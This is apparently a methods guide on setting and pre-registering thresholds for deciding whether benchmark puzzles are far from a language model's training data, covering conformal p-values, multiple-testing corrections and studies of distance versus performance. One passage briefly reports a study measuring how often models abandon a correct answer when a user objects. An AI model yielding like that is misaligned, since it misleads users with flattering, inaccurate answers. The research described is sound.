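To choose a cut-off from labelled pairs, researchers sample pairs of texts at many distances, ask people which ones are duplicates, and find the distance beyond which few pairs are duplicates. This ties the cut-off directly to what they want to detect. It also lets them estimate the cut-off's recall, which is the share of duplicates that lie within it, and its precision, which is the share of pairs within it that are duplicates.

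Suppose the group labels 300 pairs of puzzles and finds 60 duplicates. All the numbers here are invented.

| Cut-off | Duplicates within it | Other pairs within it | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 42 | 6 | 70% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 51 | 17 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.30 | 57 | 57 | 95% | 50% |

If the group reads every match, 0.30 is the best of these thresholds, because missing a copy is worse than wasting a minute of reading. If a program deletes matches automatically, 0.20 may be better.

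The precision applies only to the mix of pairs that the group labelled. If unrelated pairs are ten times as common in the real search, the precision at a threshold of 0.25 falls from 75% to 51/(51 + 170), or 23%. Recall is less sensitive to the mix, but it depends on which kinds of duplicate the sample includes. The known duplicates from the recovery test can supply some labels with little extra work.

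Labels are also specific to an embedding model, a kind of text and a definition of "duplicate". People who count two different problems as duplicates because the same algorithm solves both will choose a much larger cut-off than people who count only rewordings.

The last option is to put the cut-off at a chosen position between two controls. The midpoint between the calibration median of 0.20 and the random-token median of 0.70 is 0.45. This method adapts to the scale of the embedding model's distances and gives readers a sense of how large a distance is. But the choice of halfway is arbitrary, and the midpoint would be about 0.33 if scrambled puzzles replaced random tokens as the far control. The method also doesn't account for the spread of the calibration distances, so it has no fixed rate of false alarms. In the example, 9 of the 999 ordinary puzzles lie beyond 0.45, but with more varied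 puzzles the number could be 200.

The percentile seems the best main rule for flagging individual puzzles as unusually far from the training data, because it is the only one that fixes how often ordinary puzzles will be flagged. The position between controls is more useful for describing how large the difference is, and labelled pairs are the best basis for a duplicate search.

### The conformal p-value

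A percentile cut-off treats a puzzle just beyond the line in the same way as one that is farther out than every calibration puzzle. A conformal p-value keeps this difference. For a test item and *n* calibration items, it is

*p* = (1 + number of calibration items at least as far) / (*n* + 1).

If 12 of the 999 calibration puzzles are at least as far from the training data as the new puzzle, *p* = 13/1,000 = 0.013.

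The formula follows from ranking the new puzzle and the calibration puzzles by distance. If the new puzzle is ordinary, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 13/1,000 probability of being among the 13 farthest. In general, an ordinary item has *p* ≤ *k*/(*n* + 1) only if it is among the *k* farthest, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1), or less if there are ties. An ordinary item therefore gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. For *p* ≤ 0.05, at most 49 calibration puzzles can be at least as far away as the new one, which is the percentile rule in the table.

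The added 1 in the formula counts the test item itself and keeps the p-value from falling below 0.001. Without it, a puzzle farther out than all 999 calibration puzzles would have a p-value of 0, which no finite calibration set can justify.

This argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution of distances and the quality of the embedding model. A poor model will miss unusual puzzles, but it won't raise the rate of false alarms. The argument does require exchangeability, which means that reordering the 1,000 puzzles would not change the probability of any set of distances. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable.

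Exchangeability is easy to break. It fails if the calibration puzzles come from a different website than the ordinary puzzles the group has in mind, if instructions were removed from only one of the sets, or if copies of calibration puzzles remain in the reference corpus. It also fails if the group tries five embedding models and keeps the one that puts the new puzzles farthest from the corpus, which is one reason to fix the rule in advance.

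A low p-value is evidence against the assumption that the new puzzle is exchangeable with the calibration puzzles. The reason could be new content, but it could also be unusual length, rare names or a different layout. The p-value alone can't separate these explanations, so the matched controls are used to help distinguish them.

The probability that the puzzle is ordinary also depends on how many of the new puzzles are unusual, so it isn't simply 0.013. If 190 of 200 are ordinary, a cut-off of *p* ≤ 0.05 will flag about 9.5 of the ordinary ones on average. Even if it also flags all 10 unusual ones, nearly half of the flagged puzzles will be ordinary. A high p-value doesn't show that a puzzle is familiar either, as the CNN and Daily Mail articles illustrate.

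The 5% limit is an average over all the calibration sets the group might have drawn. The true false-alarm rate for the set it has will be somewhat higher or lower. With 999 independent calibration puzzles, the rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of possible calibration sets. With only 99, the range is about 2% to 10%, so a large calibration set is worth the effort.

### Testing 200 puzzles at once

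A threshold of *p* ≤ 0.05 will flag about 10 of 200 ordinary puzzles by chance, so 10 flagged puzzles in a set of that size are not evidence that any of them are out of distribution. In the invented example, 130 of the 200 are flagged. Chance could plausibly account for about 4 to 17, so 130 is strong evidence that the set as a whole differs from the calibration puzzles.

The range assumes that the new puzzles are independent. If one author wrote 40 of them as variations on a single idea, they may all fall on the same side of the cut-off, and the number of false alarms will vary much more. The group can allow for this by counting families of related puzzles instead of single puzzles.

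To identify individual puzzles as far from the training data, the group needs to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common method, divides the cut-off by that number. For 200 puzzles, the cut-off becomes 0.05/200, or 0.00025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. But the smallest possible p-value with 999 calibration puzzles is 0.001, so no puzzle could meet the cut-off. The group would need at least 3,999 calibration puzzles to use this correction.

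The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged puzzles to a chosen level *q*:

1. Sort the 200 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th value with *k* × *q*/200.
3. Find the largest *k* for which the value is no greater than this limit.
4. Flag the first *k* puzzles.

A cut-off of *t* produces at most about 200*t* false alarms. If it flags *k* puzzles, the share of those that are false alarms is at most about 200*t*/*k*. To keep this share at or below *q*, *t* can't exceed *kq*/200. In the example, *t* = 0.05 gives at most about 10 false alarms among 130 flagged puzzles, or 7.7%. This is below *q* = 10%, so all 130 remain flagged.

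With the stricter *q* = 5%, suppose the 90th smallest p-value is 0.022, just under its limit of 0.0225, and no larger p-value meets its own limit. The group can then flag 90 puzzles and should expect no more than about 4 or 5 of them to be ordinary. The 200 p-values are positively dependent because they all come from the same calibration set, but the procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence.

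The group needs the correction only for claims about individual puzzles. To claim that the set as a whole is unusual, it needs only a single test of the set.

### Significant and large

A two-sample permutation test compares the new puzzles with the calibration puzzles as groups. The group first chooses a statistic, such as the difference between the median distances, which is 0.18 in the example. It then shuffles the labels as it did when checking the matched controls, but this time across all 1,199 puzzles, and recomputes the difference. After *B* shuffles,

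*p* = (1 + number of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

A permutation test uses the conformal formula with shuffled datasets in place of calibration items. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) used one in *OODBench*, a benchmark of unusual images for models that process both images and text, to test whether two models scored worse on those images. None of their 2,000 shuffles produced a drop as large as the real one, which gives a p-value of 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

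A small p-value from this test shows that chance is a poor explanation for the difference, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. With enough data, even a tiny difference is significant. Suppose two sets of 10,000 puzzles have mean distances of 0.200 and 0.203, each with a standard deviation of 0.08 (invented figures). The standard error of the difference is about 0.0011, so the gap of 0.003 is more than 2.6 standard errors and *p* is below 0.01. But if the distances follow bell curves, a random puzzle from the second set is farther from the training data than one from the first only about 51% of the time, which is too small a difference to justify calling the second set out-of-distribution.

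The group should therefore decide how large a difference in medians would matter, for example 0.05, and report a confidence interval for the difference. An interval from 0.16 to 0.20 lies entirely above 0.05. An interval from 0.002 to 0.03 would be statistically significant, but the difference would be too small to support the claim.

Lin and colleagues used a percentile of ordinary variation for the opposite purpose, to argue that two sets were similar enough. Their benchmark uses images from the validation part of COCO, a standard collection of photographs, but they could check the overlap with models' training data only for images from the training part. To apply the result to their benchmark, they needed to show that unusual images selected from the two parts were alike.

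They measured the difference with the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B),

which is near zero when the sets come from the same source. They split the training-side images at random into halves many times, and computed MMD² for each split. The 95th percentile of these values, 4.47 × 10⁻⁴, became their tolerance. The 95% interval for the real difference ran from 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.21 × 10⁻⁴, so they treated the two sets as equivalent.

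Comparing halves of the same data is a sensible way to learn how much a statistic varies when nothing is different. It is weaker as a standard for equivalence, because smaller halves vary more and so produce a looser tolerance. A tolerance based on how much difference would change a model's behaviour would be more convincing. Lin and colleagues also compared the tolerance with the 95th percentile of differences after shuffling the labels. The interval is better evidence, because that percentile describes shuffled data and gives no upper limit for the real difference.

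The same paper uses another threshold, and the conclusion depends heavily on its value. Lin and colleagues examined 50 open models and estimated what share of the unusual pairings of image and object appeared in each model's training data. They counted the set as out-of-distribution for a model if the upper confidence limit on this overlap was no more than 5%. The set met that standard for 49 of the 50 models, but would have met a 2% limit for only 27.

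From these counts they inferred that at least 89% of comparable models would qualify at the 5% limit, and at least 39% at the 2% limit. These lower bounds may be too high, because many of the 50 models belong to the same families and share training data, so they are not independent trials. Lin and colleagues report both limits, which lets readers see how much the result depends on the limit chosen. The group could similarly report how many puzzles it flags at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, and name one of these as the main result.

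### Combining wording and meaning

N-gram coverage can also have a conformal p-value. Lower coverage indicates a more unusual puzzle, so the p-value uses the number of calibration puzzles with coverage at least as low as the new puzzle's. This works poorly at large N because many puzzles can tie at a coverage of 0. Suppose 400 of the 999 calibration puzzles have a coverage of 0 at N = 13. A new puzzle with a coverage of 0 then has a p-value of 401/1,000, or about 0.40. No puzzle can have a lower p-value, so coverage at N = 13 could never show that a puzzle is unusual. A smaller N gives fewer ties.

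The group should call a puzzle novel only if it passes both tests. Each test passes at most 5% of ordinary puzzles, so at most 5% can pass both, however the two measures are related. If passing either test were enough, the false alarm rate could reach 10%, and the group would have to use a cut-off of 0.025 for each test to keep the rate within 5%.

Because of the ties, it may be simpler to compute the p-value from distance alone and use coverage only to exclude puzzles that share too much wording with the corpus. The group can check the combined rule by applying it to the calibration puzzles. In an invented example, 31 of the 999 calibration puzzles and 118 of the 200 new ones have a distance above 0.34 and a coverage below 0.2 at N = 8. The false alarm rate is then about 3% (31/999).

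*OODBench* uses both kinds of combination. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each image matched the name of an object it contained. Each model flagged a pairing as unusual if the score was low or if another object's name matched the image better. Lin and colleagues made about 18,000 questions from pairings that both models flagged and 22,000 from pairings that only one flagged. The models they tested were least accurate on the first group, which suggests that requiring detectors to agree selects more extreme cases. It may also select images that are simply hard to read.

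When the aim is to find copies, a puzzle that matches on either measure should go to a human reader. Each measure finds copies that the other misses, and requiring a match on both would discard them.

### Why a duplicate cut-off can't show novelty

Removing every test item within some distance of the training data doesn't show that the remaining items are novel, though researchers often describe them that way. Suppose the group treats anything within 0.15 as a possible duplicate, and 700 of the 999 calibration puzzles lie beyond that distance (invented figures). The filter would keep all 700, even though they are in-distribution.

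Moving the single cut-off outwards to 0.34 doesn't solve the problem. It would support a claim of novelty, but using it to filter duplicates would discard 950 of the 999 calibration puzzles. The consequences of error also differ, because a duplicate filter that is too strict throws away some good puzzles, while a novelty rule that is too lenient lets the group claim generalisation on familiar material.

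The group therefore needs two cut-offs, with an ordinary range between them.

| Distance | New puzzles (invented) | What the group can say |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 or less | 3 | Possible duplicates; read the matches and remove any copies |
| Above 0.15, up to 0.34 | 67 | No near match found, but no farther away than ordinary puzzles |
| Above 0.34 | 130 | Farther than at least 95% of ordinary puzzles |

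The 67 puzzles in the middle can stay in the test set as long as the group reports their scores separately from the scores on the 130. Those 67 scores help measure how well the model solves unseen puzzles of a familiar kind.

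## Pre-registering the threshold

A cut-off is weak evidence if the group chose it after learning which puzzles would lie beyond it. The group can rule this out by pre-registering the analysis. Before it sees any results, it writes its measures, thresholds and decision rule in a dated document that it can't change without leaving a trace.

### Seven choices, 576 analyses

The group has to make at least seven choices before it can decide whether its 200 new puzzles are far from the training data. All the options in this table are defensible.

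| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference corpus | All training stages in full; the late stages plus a sample of the pretraining data | 2 |
| Text to compare | Clues and question; the same with the instruction; the same with the solution | 3 |
| N for coverage | 5, 8, 13 or 20 tokens | 4 |
| Embedding model | Two models from different families | 2 |
| Neighbour (*k*) | Nearest; tenth nearest | 2 |
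| Control | Calibration puzzles of similar length and format; the same, also matched on word frequency | 2 |
| Cut-off | 90th, 95th or 99th percentile | 3 |

Together, these choices allow 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 576 versions of the analysis, which can give different verdicts. Suppose the group counts the set as far if at least half the puzzles lie beyond the 95th percentile of calibration distances and at least half fall below the 5th percentile of calibration coverage. In the invented example, 130 of the 200 puzzles pass the distance test. If the group uses the 99th percentile instead, only 44 pass, and the set no longer counts as far. Choosing N = 13 could also change the verdict. At that length, so many calibration puzzles have a coverage of 0 that the 5th percentile is also 0, and no puzzle can fall below it.

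Once people know the model's score, they have a reason to want the puzzles classed as near to the training data or far from it. If the model solves 160 of the puzzles, its developer will want them classed as far, because the score then looks like evidence of reasoning, and a critic will want them classed as near. If the model solves only 40, the developer may still prefer "far", because it helps excuse the low score. These preferences can affect the result even if nobody cheats, since people tend to look harder for mistakes in an analysis when they dislike its outcome.

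*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed a published study in 3,072 reasonable ways. Only six of these analyses (0.2%) reproduced the original findings on all four outcomes, which is a strict standard. Agreement was about 20% for the outcomes that concerned comments.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how widely a social media post will spread. If the model only has to predict whether people will share a post at least 10 times, it can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts get that many shares. If it has to predict the number of shares, it explains only about 35% of the variation in the same data. A researcher who tried both might publish only the first result.

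### The order of work

The group can keep its choices independent of the results by working in this order:

1. Calibrate. Choose every setting using the calibration puzzles, the known duplicates from the recovery test, and perhaps some spare puzzles that won't be in the test set.
2. Freeze. Write down the settings, the cut-offs as numbers and the decision rule, and store them with the code.
3. Measure. Run the frozen code on the 200 new puzzles and record the verdict.
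4. Score. Only then give the puzzles to the model.

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes the same order for a measure that compares models by how they count tokens. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.725 because it best classified their development pairs, froze it, and then applied it to pairs they had held back. They also decided in advance that a comparison with too little valid data would get no score instead of a zero. The group needs a similar rule, because a broken search finds no matches and so makes every puzzle look new.

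The group can fix one main setting and still try others. In *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), a study of skin-lesion images, the researchers fixed *k* = 10 for their main nearest-neighbour result before computing any results, and named *k* = 1 and *k* = 50 as extra checks. The group can likewise list its second embedding model and other values of N as extra checks, and state that these checks can't change the verdict.

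Hofman and colleagues recommend registering in two phases, once before training a model and again before testing it. The group could add its second entry between steps 3 and 4. There it would list the puzzles on each side of the cut-offs and explain how it will compare their scores, so that it can't reclassify a puzzle after learning whether the model solved it.

If the group has already measured the 200 puzzles, it can no longer pre-register a threshold for them. It can call that analysis exploratory, then write new puzzles and test the threshold on those.

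### A sample rule

The group's document could contain the following rule, in which all the numbers are invented:

1. The reference corpus is all the published training data of the model version under test.
2. The text to compare is the clues and the question, without the instruction.
3. The baseline is the 999 calibration puzzles, in the same layout as the new ones.
4. Distance is the cosine distance to the nearest chunk under a named embedding model. The cut-off is the 95th percentile of the calibration distances, 0.34.
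5. Coverage uses N = 8. The cut-off is the 5th percentile of the calibration coverage, 0.15.
6. The set counts as far if at least 100 of the 200 puzzles have a distance above 0.34 and at least 100 have a coverage below 0.15.
7. The set counts as not far if fewer than 20 puzzles (10%) meet either condition. A puzzle that meets both counts once.
8. Otherwise the set is undecided. It is also undecided if the search fails for more than 10 puzzles.

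The set counts as far under this rule. The distance is above 0.34 for 130 puzzles. The median coverage is 0.12, so at least 100 puzzles have a coverage below 0.15.

The puzzles that pass the distance test may not be the same ones that pass the coverage test. If 130 pass the first and 100 pass the second, as few as 30 might pass both. The group should therefore also report how many puzzles pass both, particularly if it wants to make claims about individual puzzles.

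An ordinary set will almost never count as far under this rule, but it may count as undecided instead of "not far". Suppose 49 of the 999 calibration puzzles pass each test and 25 pass both. Then 73 pass at least one. A set of 200 ordinary puzzles would contain about 15 such puzzles on average, but about one set in ten would contain 20 or more and be undecided. This seems acceptable, because calling a set undecided makes no claim about its puzzles.

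Error rates like these are worth checking before the rule is frozen. *CleanScore* (2026), which describes a method for auditing benchmarks for contamination, reports simulations of a planned audit of five models. In the hardest cases, the uncorrected rule made a false claim in 1.1% to 1.7% of audits for each model. Across five models, the chance of at least one false claim could reach 8.5%, so the paper recommends a correction for the number of models.

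The phrase "under 10% do either" is ambiguous, so clause 7 specifies how to count a puzzle that meets both conditions. If 15 puzzles meet only the distance condition and 15 others meet only the coverage condition, 7.5% of the set meets each condition but 15% meets at least one.

Ambiguity of this kind changed the main result of *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of 12 published claims. Its registered rule set a margin of two percentage points, with an added clause about using a claim's own margin if it stated one. The researchers first applied this clause, which raised the number of claims below their planning threshold from one to five. They later realised that none of the sources had stated a margin, so the clause should not have applied. By then, their published figure of four, which also reflected another ruling, had stood for ten days.

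### Dating the document and reporting changes

Public registries such as OSF and AsPredicted record when a researcher submits a document. The researcher can keep the document private at first, which keeps a new test set out of later web crawls. For example, Li (2026) registered under an embargo for *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*.

The document can include a hash of the puzzle file instead of the puzzles themselves. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits even one character. When the group publishes the puzzles, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed since registration. The group should also include hashes of the code and the calibration set.

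A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not when someone wrote it. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) states that its time stamps and hashes are local records, not entries in a third-party registry. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers committed their criteria, prompts and judging scripts to a git repository so that its history would show any tampering. However, the owner of a repository can rewrite its history, and others may not notice unless they have a copy. Submitting the document to a registry as well takes little extra work.

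Plans often have to change, so the group should leave the original text alone and add dated amendments recording what changed, why, and which results the group had already seen. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) is a good example. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and revised them on 20 April, after the release. The team reports that none of its members had inspected the validation outcomes before 21 April, and that the revision changed the predictions but not the hypotheses, scoring rule or statistical tests.

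If a change to the plan could affect the verdict, the group should report the result with and without it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists eight deviations from its plan, including the use of 287 requests instead of 300 and a simpler method of computing confidence intervals. The researchers also tried the planned method, resampling within task types, and all ten comparisons they checked remained above zero. The group should also report any earlier use of the test data. Li discloses that the evaluation of the released model was the second use of the same test data.

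### A registered test of self-knowledge

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, pre-registered a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They used nine evaluations and 12 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. They split eight of the evaluations into a development part and a test part, and used only the development part to choose their settings. Before scoring any predictions on the test part, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes and what they would say if any of them failed.

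They derived the numerical bounds from the development results by fixed rules. Each upper bound was the development value plus 0.10. For claims that one method was no better than another, they allowed an advantage of up to 0.05, one fifth of the average correlation of 0.25 that their best method of asking models had reached in development.

They then ran the test once. Nine of the 13 registered claims held, one held in part, and three did not hold. One of the three concerned a method that predicts a model's behaviour by testing it on generated practice scenarios. Giving the scenario generator the actual evaluation questions had improved the predictions by 0.22 in development, but the difference in the test was −0.01. Another was that larger models would have an advantage of less than 0.05 in predicting their own behaviour. The estimated advantage was 0.02, but its interval ran from −0.12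 to 0.17, which was too wide to support the claim.

Fixing the list of evaluations also settled a close case. For the practice-scenario method without the actual questions, Blandfort and Pawar had registered a correlation below 0.12 as the bound. The average was 0.105 on the eight evaluations they had named for this purpose, but adding the ninth would have raised it to 0.14. If they had left the list open, they could have chosen which average to use after seeing both.

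Nine out of 13 is hard to interpret as a success rate because some of the bounds were easy to meet. For example, the correlation between models' direct self-reports and their behaviour was 0.03, and the bound allowed anything up to 0.17. Blandfort and Pawar also froze the document in their own repository, so its date is less secure than a registry's. The failures still show which development results did not hold up.

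No published paper seems to have pre-registered an out-of-distribution threshold for a language-model test set, though a public registry may hold one. The fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered a related check. A harness is the software around a model, and the check flags a test item if it shares a five-word sequence of medium frequency with the data used to search for a better harness. The check is registered as descriptive and doesn't involve the model's training data.

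### How pre-registration reached machine learning

Medical researchers set up the first study registries in the 1960s to help recruit participants for clinical trials. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the modern practice of preregistration to parapsychology, where Martin Johnson introduced it at a new journal in 1974. Over the past decade or so, preregistration has become common in experimental psychology, medicine and economics.

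Machine learning was slower to adopt pre-registration. Two large conferences, ICCV in 2019 and NeurIPS in 2021, held workshops on it, but Søgaard and colleagues saw no change in practice as a result. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of research on language processing and found only four papers that mentioned pre-registration. They proposed a list of questions for researchers to answer before starting a study. They also recommended registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

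One objection to pre-registration is that much of machine learning is exploration. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that researchers may struggle to predict which model settings they will need to search. Søgaard and colleagues discuss a related worry, that rewarding pre-registration would push the field towards confirming hypotheses and away from open-ended work. These are reasonable objections to requiring pre-registration for every study, but they matter less for a threshold, because the group can explore freely on the calibration puzzles before it freezes anything.

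Peeking is harder to prevent, because someone studying an existing dataset can run the analysis first and then register the result as a prediction. A clinical trial has a clear starting point, when the first patient is treated. Requiring registration before data collection would solve this, but would allow only one registered study per dataset. A group with a newly written test set can meet that requirement the first time it uses the set. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also concede that a dishonest researcher could register several plans and reveal only the one that worked.

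Another criticism of pre-registration is that it makes research more transparent but doesn't by itself improve the reasoning or theory behind it. Likewise, if the embedding model can't distinguish new puzzles from old ones, registering a threshold in advance won't make the model's distances more meaningful.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, argue that ordinary pre-registration offers little protection with language models because anyone can run a released model at any time. They propose that researchers register their analysis and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. To test this, they took prompts and settings that had produced a false result on one model and ran them on the next model released. The false result disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on another.

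Chance could explain much of the second figure. In that task, models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, for 100 pairs in which each day was equally likely to be the right answer. A false result meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time. A model guessing at random would choose the second day fewer than 53 times in about 69% of runs, close to the 73% Thomas and colleagues observed. Waiting for a new model still protects against lucky results, but the 73% figure is weak evidence about whether prompts tuned to one model work on the next.

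The group could use the same approach with its puzzles. Nobody could measure the puzzles against the next model's final training data in advance, because that data wouldn't exist yet. For the same reason, the group couldn't calculate a cut-off such as 0.34, so it would have to register a formula, such as the 95th percentile of distances for puzzles held out of the new data. The average wait for a new model from any of the four companies in the study was 14.5 days, but the group would probably have to wait much longer because it needs a model with open training data.

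## Checking whether distance predicts model performance

The registered rule can class the 200 puzzles as far from the training data, but it doesn't show that a model does worse on far puzzles. The similarity hypothesis is that a model does better on items closer to its training data. Tests of this hypothesis, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues call a "near truism", have given mixed results, partly because distance is hard to separate from difficulty.

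To test the hypothesis on its puzzles, the group needs to know each puzzle's distance from the training data and how often the model solves it. The group then has to compare puzzles of similar difficulty, length and topic, since any of these could affect both numbers.

### How difficulty creates a false relation

Suppose the model solves 90% of easy puzzles and 50% of hard ones, regardless of their distance from the training data. Suppose also that most of the 130 puzzles beyond the cut-off of 0.34 are hard, and most of the 70 within it are easy. All these numbers are invented.

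| Distance | Easy puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | All puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.34 | 45 of 50 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 55 of 70 (79%) |
| Above 0.34 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 77 of 130 (59%) |

The last column seems to show that distance hurts the model, but the other two columns show no effect. This could easily happen in practice, because someone trying to write an original puzzle may add more clues and categories, which makes the puzzle harder as well as more unusual.

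Difficulty can also hide a real effect of distance. Suppose the model solves 90% of easy and 60% of hard puzzles near the training data, but only 80% and 50% far from that data. If the near set has 20 easy and 50 hard puzzles and the far set has 100 easy and 30 hard ones, the model solves 69% of the near puzzles and 73% of the far ones.

With more than two levels of difficulty, the group can use a logistic regression:

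log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) = *a* + *b*·*d*ᵢ + *c*·*h*ᵢ + *e*·ℓᵢ + *t*,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model solves puzzle *i*, *d*ᵢ is the puzzle's distance, *h*ᵢ its difficulty, ℓᵢ its length and *t* a term for its topic. The hypothesis predicts that *b* is negative. If *b* were −2, moving a puzzle from 0.20 to 0.38 would multiply the odds of solving it by exp(−0.36), or 0.70, and a 70% chance would fall to about 62%. The estimate is reliable only if the set contains both easy and hard puzzles at each distance.

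The group also needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model, such as the share of people who solve each puzzle or the number of deductions a solver program makes. Adjusting for other models' scores instead could remove part of the effect being tested. If those models trained on much the same web text, their scores already reflect how familiar each puzzle is.

*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) shows how much such adjustments can matter, although it sorts benchmark questions by how widely their loss varies, not by distance. Questions whose loss varied widely had an accuracy advantage of 7.3 percentage points. Adjusting for average loss reduced the advantage to 3.7 points, and also adjusting for one model's accuracy and its preference for the right answer over the wrong ones reduced it to 1.4.

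For questions about facts, fame is another confounder. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, exposure in the training data correlates strongly with Wikipedia page views. Questions about a famous person may therefore be both closer to the training data and easier for anyone to answer.

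A set of 200 puzzles is also small for this comparison. If the model solves about two-thirds of them, the difference in solve rate between the 130 far puzzles and the 70 near ones has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so we could easily miss a true gap of 10 points.

### Copying the nearest answer

In *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) ran an early test of how much the nearest training example reveals about the answer. They embedded every example in eleven classification and question-answering datasets, found the closest training example to each test example by cosine similarity, and copied its label. The training examples came from each dataset's own training split, so the study doesn't measure distance from pretraining data.

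The table compares this method with random labels and with RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned on each dataset. The figures are accuracy in per cent, for embeddings from SimCSE, a general-purpose model.

| Dataset | Random labels | Copied label | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic of a news article) | 25.7 | 89.8 | 95.5 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 45.5 | 81.1 | 94.6 |
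| SST-2 (sentiment of review sentences) | 48.9 | 78.9 | 96.8 |
| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 50.2 | 72.8 | 95.2 |
| MRPC (paraphrase or not) | 56.5 | 62.7 | 92.1 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 33.2 | 45.9 | 89.9 |
| WinoGrande (which person a sentence refers to) | 49.6 | 51.8 | 78.4 |
| ANLI (like MNLI, but written to fool models) | 33.9 | 35.3 | 57.4 |

Copying worked best on text that people had written for their own purposes, such as tweets and reviews. It barely beat chance on WinoGrande and ANLI, where the fine-tuned model also scored lowest. This fits the similarity hypothesis, but Kambhatla and colleagues note that datasets of naturally written text also tend to be easier to learn. MRPC is a counterexample, because the model reached 92% even though copying gained only 6 points over random labels.

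A label copied from the nearest training example can be right even if the two texts aren't duplicates. Two articles about the same insurance lawsuit are probably both business news, even if they report different rulings. Copying is still an easy check to run on the puzzles. If each puzzle asks which of five houses has the parrot, the group can copy the answer from the nearest training puzzle. A score near 20%, about what guessing would get, would mean that the nearest puzzles don't reveal the answers, although a model could still learn from them how to solve the test puzzles.

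### Weak correlations across ordinary tasks

Yauney and colleagues tested the similarity hypothesis against complete pretraining corpora in 2023. They first varied the language of a single task, which was to decide whether each of 1,000 forum posts was about bicycles or theoretical computer science. They translated the posts from English into several languages and gave each version to Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on the mostly English text of the Pile.

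The model scored highest on the English version, whose token distribution was also the closest to the Pile's. When the researchers translated only part of each post, scores tended to fall as the translated share grew. A harder task, which asks whether one sentence implies another, gave similar results. Most of this evidence comes from comparing English with everything else, since the measure couldn't make fine comparisons among the distant languages.

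They then compared different English-language tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of benchmark tasks. They computed six measures of similarity for three models, two of them with and without worked examples in the prompt. None of the 30 resulting correlations with performance was significant after correction for the number of tests, but with only about 16 tasks, a correlation needed a magnitude of roughly 0.7 to be significant. The two largest, −0.67 and −0.64, were in the direction the hypothesis predicts, with Flan-T5 XL doing better on tasks whose word pairs were distributed more like those in its pretraining data. The comparison left out the more than 1,800 tasks on which Flan-T5 XL was later trained.

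Comparing examples within one task should reduce the problem of differing difficulty. Yauney and colleagues took up to 100 examples from each task, including a set of logic-grid puzzles, and found each one's highest cosine similarity to any document in the Pile. The examples that Pythia answered correctly were not significantly more similar to the Pile than those it got wrong. This null result is also weak, because Pythia's overall scores were within about 20 points of chance on a scale where 100 is perfect. If a model is mostly guessing, many of its right answers are due to luck, which distance can't predict.

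Their clearest argument against relying on similarity alone came from keeping the text and changing the question. They asked the model whether each forum post was written before or after noon, which the text doesn't reveal. Accuracy fell to chance, although the posts were nearly as similar to the Pile as before.

Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved the hypothesis. All the tasks may have been so close to the training data that the remaining differences were too small to matter, and larger models might behave differently.

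### Density around each test question

In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used training density, which rises with the number and closeness of similar training texts, instead of the distance to the nearest one. They first varied the density themselves by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on about 100,000 practice questions for the exam benchmark MMLU, plus material based on 1,000 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions. Different runs included up to three paraphrases of each chosen question, with or without an exact copy.

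Both kinds of addition raised accuracy on the chosen questions. Adding an exact copy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9. The regression gave each question its own baseline, so it compared a hard question with itself under different training sets. It also adjusted for length and subject.

When measured density replaced the list of additions as the predictor, higher density predicted higher accuracy and lower perplexity. This shows that density can detect copies that help a model, but not that the ordinary variation in density between questions matters, because the planted texts caused most of the difference here.

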